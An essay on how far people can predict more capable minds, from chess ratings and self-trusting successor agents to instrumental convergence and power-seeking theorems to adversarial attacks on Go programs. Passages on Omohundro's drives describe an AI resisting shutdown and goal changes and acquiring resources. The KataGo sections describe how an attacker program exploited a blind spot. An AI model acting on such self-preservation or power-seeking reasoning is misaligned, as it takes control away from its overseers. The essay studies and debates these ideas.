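After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is A's actual score, E_A is A's expected score, and K is a number fixed by the federation, such as 20. If A is rated 400 points above the opponent and draws, A loses 20 × (0.91 − 0.5), or about 8 points. The system uses only results, not moves, so someone who didn't know the rules of chess could run it.

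The formula also makes predictions about players who have never met. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, A should average 0.99 points per game against C. This could be wrong, for example if C had a style that A found unusually difficult. Testing a prediction this extreme takes many games, since C should score only about one point in a hundred games. The formula also doesn't predict how often players will draw. A score of 91 from a hundred games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

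### When outcome predictions fail

The airport passenger doesn't need to know the route, but she does need to know that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a journey and knows the city well enough. More generally, predicting an outcome requires knowledge of the agent's goal, evidence that the agent is competent, and a domain where it is clear what counts as success.

If an observer is wrong about an agent's goal, the agent's competence makes the prediction worse. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a player with an 800-point rating lead has taken a bribe to lose. The player's expected score falls from 0.99 to 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. Even a stronger player's expected score could not exceed 0.98, because a player who wants to lose can do so at any strength. For a very capable mind, most of the uncertainty about the outcome may therefore come from uncertainty about its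 goal.

People can sometimes infer a goal from an agent's record. Arbital suggests that if the results of an agent's past actions can be described briefly, an observer might guess that those results were the goal and expect similar ones in future. This seems reasonable, but it can fail if the agent has a reason to mislead. A chess hustler may deliberately lose several games for small stakes to look like a bad player, then win when someone agrees to play for a large sum.

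A competent agent may also fail if it starts from a bad position. Yudkowsky points out that the passenger needn't know where in the city the drive begins. But if the airport were 300 kilometres away and the flight left in an hour, even the best driver could not get her there in time. Chess ratings come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces, so they don't predict what will happen if the stronger player gives up a queen. Even the strongest player cannot checkmate an opponent with only a king. Forecasters can allow for a handicap if they have results from similar games. Among amateur Go players, for example, one rank is worth about one extra stone at the start, so a game between players four ranks apart is roughly even if the weaker player gets four extra stones.

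A program's record can also fail to predict its results against an opponent who has found a weakness. Suppose a program loses whenever a game reaches an unusual kind of position and wins otherwise. If ordinary opponents reach such a position in one game out of 100, its 99 percent record accurately predicts its results against them. But an opponent who knows the weakness and can reach such a position in nine games out of ten will beat the program 90 percent of the time. Go programs stronger than any human have had weaknesses of this kind.

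Chess has an exact definition of winning, but many goals outside games do not. If someone asks a capable agent to make a country prosperous, observers might expect it to succeed but disagree about what counts as prosperity. Even when the goal is clear, people can predict only the outcomes the agent is aiming for. The passenger can predict that her friend will get her to the airport, but not whether he will drive past the stadium or run a red light. If red lights matter to her, she also has to find out whether he cares about stopping at them.

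### The ball that always reaches the bottom

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predicting an outcome without predicting the steps is nothing special, because we can do it even where no intelligence is involved. We can't calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but we know that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

Another reader replied with a simpler imaginary machine, in which a ball falls past pegs and goes left or right at each one. Suppose there are ten rows of pegs and each direction is equally likely. The ball can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths, and they all lead to the bottom. Anyone who knows the odds at each peg can work this out without considering where the ball is heading. But an observer who knows the odds of each of Kasparov's moves can't predict that he will beat an amateur without also knowing that he is trying to win.

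Replacing the ball and Deep Blue with random imitations shows the same thing. A ball sent left or right at each peg by a coin toss would still reach the bottom, but RandomBlue, Arbital's random imitation of Deep Blue, would lose to the amateur.

A ball and an agent also respond differently to obstacles. A ball that rolls into a hollow stays there because it can't climb a little to fall further, whereas an agent can look for another way, like the husband bringing home wine in Dennett's example. William James made a similar point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If a card separates iron filings from a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but Romeo will find a way round or over a wall to reach Juliet.

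Another reader thought a thermostat was a better comparison. If it is set to 20 degrees, people can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. In this reader's view, predicting Kasparov's win or the arrival at the airport is not mysterious, because in each case a system chooses its actions to produce the result.

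The thermostat is more like Deep Blue than the ball, because a switch that turned the heating on at random for the same share of the time would let the room freeze in a cold spell. Yet hardly anyone would call a thermostat intelligent. The pinball objection therefore fails as it stands, but it is right that people can predict outcomes without a special theory of intelligence. An intelligent agent differs mainly in how many kinds of obstacle it can get round. For example, a caretaker can phone a plumber if the boiler breaks, which a thermostat cannot do.

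### Approving a mind without knowing what it will do

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it would choose moves likely to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes this kind of reasoning, judging a mind without being able to predict exactly what it will do. People also reason this way about themselves. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know what she will come up with, but she expects the extra time to improve her move.

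Some researchers want to know how a program could reason in this way about a more capable successor it is designing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the program cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, by Vinge's Principle. They think existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general that had to run a whole war would be a very different problem.

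Much of the early work studied a designer that acts only on what it can prove. The designer doesn't know what its successor will do, so it can't prove each action safe separately. But it might prove that the successor will act only after proving the action safe. The designer then has to infer that the action is safe from the fact that the successor has proved it. If both use the same formal system, the designer needs to trust every proof in that system, including its own.

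A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic from proving that all its own proofs are trustworthy. Under the theorem, if a system with basic arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that all its proofs were trustworthy could prove that sentence for every P, including 0 = 1, and so could prove that 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

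A designer can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a slightly weaker system, but then every generation is weaker than the one before. If the original designer had ten extra assumptions and each generation had to give one up, the chain would end after ten successors.

Trusting a successor without any argument causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but each day it waits because it trusts its future self to make sure the button gets pressed. It will never press the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this *procrastination paradox* and notes that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for a good enough option rather than the best one.

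Researchers have since tried several ways around these problems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency by weakening what agents know about their own knowledge. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on approximate trust over a limited period instead of full certification.

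Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch basic results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value instead of requiring proof. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many similar obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics, so whether an agent avoids them probably depends on how it handles probabilities. The new results also need strong assumptions. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal research notes, any error in an agent's knowledge of what its future self will judge best weakens the result by the same amount. All this work concerns idealised agents, and engineers can't yet use it to certify the successor of a real AI system.

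*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement, in which an automatic gate approves or rejects each proposed new version of a program. It proves that any gate that always reaches a decision must sometimes reject a real improvement or approve a version that isn't one. Much like the program in Turing's proof, a proposed version can run the gate on itself, then perform badly if approved and well if rejected. A gate that approves only versions with a sound proof of improvement never approves a bad one, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, but it also gives no reason to think people would always judge correctly.

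A gate that judges new versions of a program only by their scores on tests with a time limit can decide correctly by running the tests. However, Moser and colleagues show that the program can still get worse. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, so its score is 0. Each new version solves one of the tasks quickly but loses the ability to solve another. The score rises by one each time, so the gate approves every version. After five updates the score is 5, but the program can solve only five tasks instead of ten. Tests with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

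## What can be predicted when a mind's goals are unknown

The airport passenger can predict where her friend's car will stop because she knows where he means to take her. Someone facing a new kind of mind may not know its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who offered some predictions in Hanson's 1998 discussion of the Singularity, thought people could still foresee a good deal about such a mind.

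### Bostrom's reply to Vinge

Bostrom noticed that people used the word "Singularity" for several claims at once: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligent machines would appear, and that nobody could predict what followed. He was not at all sure of the last claim, and thought it unfortunate that some people had made it part of the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking further.

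He also pointed out how strong the claim is. It means that people not only know little about the world after the Singularity but cannot know more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the change go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did. This shows that the claim has an unwelcome consequence, not that it is false. A better test is whether anyone can produce a well-supported prediction of the kind it rules out, and Bostrom offered three:

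- A superintelligence would colonise space in every direction, in a growing sphere whose edge moved at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.
- A superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and would not change the most basic ones.

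He drew what he called the track hypothesis from the last of these. People could list the values the makers might plausibly have. Each set of values would define a track, and events on that track would lead towards a world that satisfied those values as fully as possible.

Bostrom admitted that someone could know which course a mind would take and still know little about where it led. They might be sure that the mind would maximise pleasure, but not know which arrangement of matter contained the most pleasure or be able to imagine what that pleasure would feel like. He accepted that in this last sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But people could still predict much of what posthumans did, just as zoologists can predict a bat's flight without knowing what sonar feels like.

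### Design, inheritance and shared means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An evolved alien would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them and might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

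Even so, he thought people could approach the prediction of a superintelligence in three ways:

- **Design.** If its makers can give it a goal that it keeps, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, even before anyone has built it.
- **Inheritance.** If engineers copy a human brain into software, the copy may have the original person's motives and keep some of them as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt them.
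- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some means are useful for so many ends that an agent will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is.

Knowing how an agent was designed or what it inherited helps an observer predict its behaviour by revealing its goal. An observer who never learns the goal can rely only on convergent reasons. Bostrom thought that predicting from convergent reasons becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

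### Why different goals might call for the same means

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the argument a few years earlier. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that wants only to play chess and is intelligent enough to foresee the effects of its actions:

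- If someone turns it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this.
- If it improves its own program, it will play better in every later game.
- If someone changes its goal, it will stop pursuing the one it has now, so it has a reason to protect that goal.
- With more matter and energy it could pursue chess more effectively, so it has a reason to acquire them.

Omohundro also expected such systems to remove inconsistencies from their own preferences. A traveller might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she pays $10 for each move to a city she prefers, three moves will bring her back to where she started with $30 less. A system that examined itself would have a reason to correct such preferences, and would come to behave more like the rational agent of economics. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone who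 would exploit an inconsistency loses little by keeping it, and removing it takes effort.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, but he mentions exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others would trade with it. Better reasoning is also not always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

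An agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources after achieving it. Bostrom imagines one that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 in 1,000 and each check halves it. The chance never reaches zero, so an agent that gives up nothing by checking will go on forever. But if each check is as bad for the agent as a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the tenth is not worth making, and it stops after nine. The argument for unlimited acquisition therefore depends on how much the agent must give up to get resources. Bostrom expects this to become extremely little for a superintelligence with no rivals, because it could launch one probe that builds copies of itself and collects the remaining resources.

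Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that Omohundro's argument fails from the start, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, and that space contains no move for stopping someone from unplugging the machine. This is right about Deep Blue, which searched through chess positions and could not represent its own power supply. But Omohundro's argument covers only systems that can predict what their actions will do to the world and to themselves, and the objection does not apply to those. Before predicting that a machine will protect itself, an observer should therefore find out whether it can represent being turned off.

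### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's thesis is that agents are "likely" to pursue certain means, but he doesn't say how likely. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated a version of the idea precisely enough to prove it. They model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with random results. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They ask what an observer who knows the states and actions, but not the rewards, can predict about what optimal policies usually do.

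A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork where going left leads only to end state A, and going right leads to a junction where it can choose end state B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and it cares only about its long-run average reward.

The observer treats the four rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The agent goes left only if A is the best, so it goes right with probability 3/4, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *n* end states on the right and one on the left, the probability of going right is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 percent when *n* is 99.

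If A represents being switched off, the observer can predict that the agent will probably avoid it. But the observer can't predict where the agent will end up, because B, C and D each have a probability of only 1/4.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Going left therefore gives the agent a power of 1/2 (*n* = 1), and going right gives it 3/4 (*n* = 3).

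The theorem holds even without independent draws. Any four rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders, of which 6 put the 10 at A and 18 put it somewhere on the right. The general proof pairs each order in which A is the best state with the order produced by swapping A's and B's rewards, which makes the right-hand path better. Different orders remain different after the swap, so the left-hand path can never be better in more orders than the right-hand path. The proof works whenever the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

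Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on a single final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

However, an agent is not always more likely to choose the action that gives it more power. In another of their examples, going north can lead to any of three ends, while going north-east can lead to only two of them, but by a shorter route. North gives a power of 3/4 and north-east gives 2/3. Yet an agent that cares even slightly about arriving early will go north only if the best end is the one that north-east can't reach, which has a probability of 1/3.

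### Whether real goals behave like random ones

Engineers don't choose a machine's goals by shuffling rewards, so the behaviour that most orders of the rewards favour may not be the most likely. Suppose engineers want their machine to prefer A and have a 90 percent chance of succeeding, and that its rewards are random if they fail. It will go left with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4, or 92.5 percent, although most orders favour going right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they count every order equally and that some may be more likely in practice, but they reply that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad behaviour.

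Real goals can also favour survival more strongly than random ones do. People build machines to deliver parcels, clean floors or play chess. A machine that is switched off can't do any of these jobs, so each goal gives it a reason to stay on while there is work to do. Whether the theorem overstates or understates this tendency depends on which goals people give to machines and how well they succeed.

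The 3/4 probability also depends on how the observer divides the world into end states. If B, C and D are the same room with a vase in three different places, and the agent does not care about vases, they count as one end state and the probability falls to 1/2. An observer would need to know which differences could matter to the mind, and that is part of what they don't know about its goals.

The theorem is also limited to optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues say that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of possible actions. Going left leads to two end states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and an agent exploring at random would almost certainly never find either. If the rewards are independent, an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/5. An agent that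 hasn't found those two knows of only three end states, two of them on the left, so it goes left with probability 2/3.

A more capable agent would be more likely to find the hidden actions, which supports Bostrom's claim that this kind of prediction improves with intelligence. But an observer who overlooks an option the agent can see will count the end states wrongly and may predict the wrong path. As in the sketch of the air conditioner, a mind that knows more physics than its observers may have many such options.

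### From what is useful to what an agent will do

Several philosophers have argued that even if the thesis about useful means were true, it would predict less than people suppose. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the claim that it would be valuable for an agent to *have* resources, technology and so on from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to *pursue* them, which Bostrom joins together. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to pursue it because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and develop advanced technology.

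Some people reply that a superintelligence would face much lower costs. Gallow answers that this assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. This answer seems hasty, since an agent that gets what it needs in a second gives up less of whatever else it wants than one that takes ten years, unless it dislikes the process of getting it.

To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other, so which act Sia is more likely to choose depends on how probable those desires are. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards the rest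 of Bostrom's list.

The bias towards later choices fits the fork example, but Gallow does not equate it with a bias towards resources or survival. For example, a prize that the winner must spend on one particular thing adds to their resources without giving them more choices. When a reader criticised a draft of the paper, Gallow replied that the reader should object to how he spread probability over desires, and asked which distribution he should use instead. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that agents in general will "probably" seek power, because that claim also depends on a distribution over desires.

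Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, an observer can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, if one path leads to ends A and B and another leads to C and D, the observer can't tell which gives more power without knowing something about how much the agent values each end. A path that leads to all four clearly gives at least as much power as either. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The thesis is therefore more useful for predicting the most capable minds than for predicting the ordinary machines on which people could test it.

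An argument that artificial agents will disempower humanity must show that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

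Thorstad considers whether mistakes in training could produce agents that care too little about anything besides their goals. He describes an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. He replies that such cases mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this answer is better evidence of the model's knowledge of morality than of how it would act if it had the chance.

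Philosophers disagree even about the tendency to keep one's goals, which Gallow's model supports. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require it. An agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because once the goal has gone there is nothing left for it to fail at. One reader replied, when *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* appeared on the forum LessWrong, that people will probably build agents that judge the whole future by their present goals. The reader expressed this as a quantity for the agent to maximise:

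E[ Σ_t V_t0(s_t) ]

Here s_t is the state of the world at time *t*, V_t0 measures how good that state is by the agent's goals at the present time t0, and E is the average over what might happen. Suppose such an agent makes ten paper boats a day and values nothing else. If it loses interest after five of the next ten days, it will make 50 boats instead of 100. That is worse by its present goals, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Southan and colleagues may be right that rationality alone does not give an agent this reason, but to predict a particular agent, an observer needs to know only whether it judges the future by its present goals.

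These disputes all concern fairly broad tendencies. Bostrom himself says that an agent with convergent reasons to seek resources or safety may still be hard to predict, because it could pursue them in ways that would never occur to people, perhaps using physics they haven't discovered.

### Limits that bind any mind

We can predict that a mind won't do certain things, whatever its goals, because no mind can do them. According to relativity, no signal travels faster than light. When Mars is 15 light-minutes away, news of a rockfall there takes at least 15 minutes to reach Earth, and any response takes at least another 15 to get back. A mind on Earth, however intelligent, therefore can't affect anything on Mars in response until at least half an hour after the rockfall. A copy of that mind on Mars could respond sooner, but a message between the two copies would take at least 15 minutes to arrive.

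The speed of light also limits Bostrom's growing sphere. A thousand years after a mind launches its first probes, it can't have used any star more than a thousand light-years away. In 2012 he added that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put the remaining galaxies permanently out of reach. But physics sets only the sphere's maximum size. To predict that there will be a sphere, Bostrom has to assume that the mind wants more resources, can make probes with few resources, and has no rivals who got there first.

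Mathematics also limits what a mind can do. Suppose a mind has to put five parcels of different weights in order, using only a balance that shows which of two parcels is heavier. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so six weighings can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. No method can therefore guarantee the right order in fewer than seven weighings.

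*Computational complexity* is the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that when chess is extended to boards of any size, the work needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the board's size. On a large enough board, no physical computer could work out the right move in every position. The proof does not limit play on the ordinary board, which has a fixed size.

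Other supposed limits may be less firm. No published method lets an ordinary computer factor very large numbers quickly, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. A quantum computer could do it quickly using Shor's method. An observer who calls a task impossible because no person knows how to do it may be describing only the limits of human methods.

The world can also be too complicated for any mind to predict in detail. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that some writers expect this to limit how intelligent anything can usefully become. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Instruments a million times more precise extend it by about 40. People can therefore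 be fairly confident that a greater mind won't know whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, though it may not need to know if it can prepare for both rain and dry weather.

Limits like these rule out some acts but don't determine which of the rest a mind will choose. If a mind has 1,000 conceivable acts and physics and mathematics rule out 900, an observer who knows nothing else has a 1 in 100 chance of naming the one it will choose. Similarly, the proof about the balance rules out any method that always sorts the parcels in six weighings, but an observer can't use it to predict which two parcels the mind will weigh first, or whether it will want to sort them at all.

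## How well people have predicted game programs and language models

No known mind exceeds people at nearly everything, but some machines outperform every person at particular tasks. Predictions about chess and Go programs are the easiest to test, because the programs' goal is known and each game has a clear result. Predictions about language models, which learn to write text from huge amounts of it, are harder to test, but these models do a much wider range of things.

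### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined its neural network and found that many of its internal representations still corresponded to concepts human players use.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put it on a more advanced square, inviting Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour, which looks pointless, matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players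 usually value the queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six in total. White then stands better, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not moved.

To find such ideas, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with lines that it rejected. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. They looked for another list, *v*, that consisted mostly of zeros and satisfied

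v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at every step *t*. Here z_t⁺ is the network's list for the preferred line, z_t⁻ is its list for a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, if *v* is (0, 1, 0) and the other lists are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 1, 4), the results are 5 and 1, so the condition holds. A *v* that meets the condition throughout picks out something the preferred line has more of, which makes it a candidate for a concept. They also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

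Many candidates were ideas that people already had, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried teaching each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6 percent of them. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain them consistently better than human games did, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

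Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. Next they studied its moves and calculations for those positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. They received no descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Moves found before studying | Moves found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
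| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they found 25 percent of the moves before studying and 47 percent afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The net gain was 11 puzzles, and with that mix of gains, ties and losses, the standard error would be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so it probably wasn't luck.

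It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less likely to be affected in this way. Training on concept positions helped the weaker version of AlphaZero much more than training on random ones. No grandmasters practised on random positions, so the study can't rule out that they just learned to look for stranger moves.

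A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted its moves. Even after studying, some of the best players in the world missed more than half the moves. These were unusually hard positions, in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the grandmasters would presumably do better on ordinary ones. The misses fit Vinge's Principle, but the gains count somewhat against the goldfish comparison, since the grandmasters got better at predicting a player stronger than themselves. The ideas could help even if they didn't feel natural at first. One grandmaster described a plan as "useful" but "not natural", and the grandmaster who studied that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

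### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The grandmasters could assume that AlphaZero's moves were good. Go players assumed the same about KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, until another program learned to beat it.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves it favoured, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. The attacker's training took about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's.

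The attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which was playing at a setting far stronger than the best human players, but the attacker lost to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so each would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. A human player would see the danger and defend, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Longer search helped only a little. With ten million steps of search per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of its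 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

Pelrine could not have named the moves KataGo would make when it played well, but he could predict a particular mistake and plan a whole game around it. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, since an observer who can't predict a stronger player's good moves may still predict some of its bad ones.

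Predictions of outcomes were less accurate, because KataGo's weakness had not shown up in its games against ordinary opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo.

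Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows their results alongside those of Wang and colleagues. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by FAR.AI, the institute that ran it.

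| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
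| New kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and each worked well against attackers the program had already played against, but they did not stop new ones. Most of the new attackers used rings of a different size or with different stones inside. To a human player, these differences are slight and the new rings are no harder to defend against than the old ones. In one attack that used no ring, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and at a lower search setting it lost 91 percent of those games.

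Wu had suggested in early 2023, in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, that the original weakness came from a shortcut KataGo had learned for judging whether a group was safe, in which information about the empty points around the group passes from stone to stone. The shortcut would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training would rarely correct it. He was more than 70 percent confident that the main causes were the lack of examples of it failing and KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches.

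The third defence tested half of that explanation by using a network that does not work in patches, and that network still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues now think a likelier cause is that the programs learn by playing against themselves, and so rarely meet an opponent who plays differently. Wu's point about the lack of examples may still be right. But although he knew KataGo's design better than anyone, he could not work out from it everything that training had produced. Dennett's design stance was easier to use on programs whose rules people had written.

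In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's vulnerability among the imperfections of such programs, but it relied on this earlier research and did not test a newer version. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work as a defence.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

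A Go program makes only one kind of decision, but people use language models for law, medicine, programming and much else. Nobody can test a model on every task before using it, so users see a few of its answers and guess where else it will succeed.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing whether a model had answered one question correctly and then judging how it would do on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests. People's guesses followed a pattern consistent enough for a program to learn to predict them, but the models' successes did not follow that pattern.

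When mistakes were heavily penalised, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 20. Users see that a model is weak, so they give it only ten easy questions, which it gets right 99 percent of the time. Their average score is 9.9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9 points. They trust a stronger model with 60 questions, and it gets 57 right, for a score of 57 − 3 × 20 = −3 points. The stronger model may be more accurate on every question, but users score lower with it because they trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

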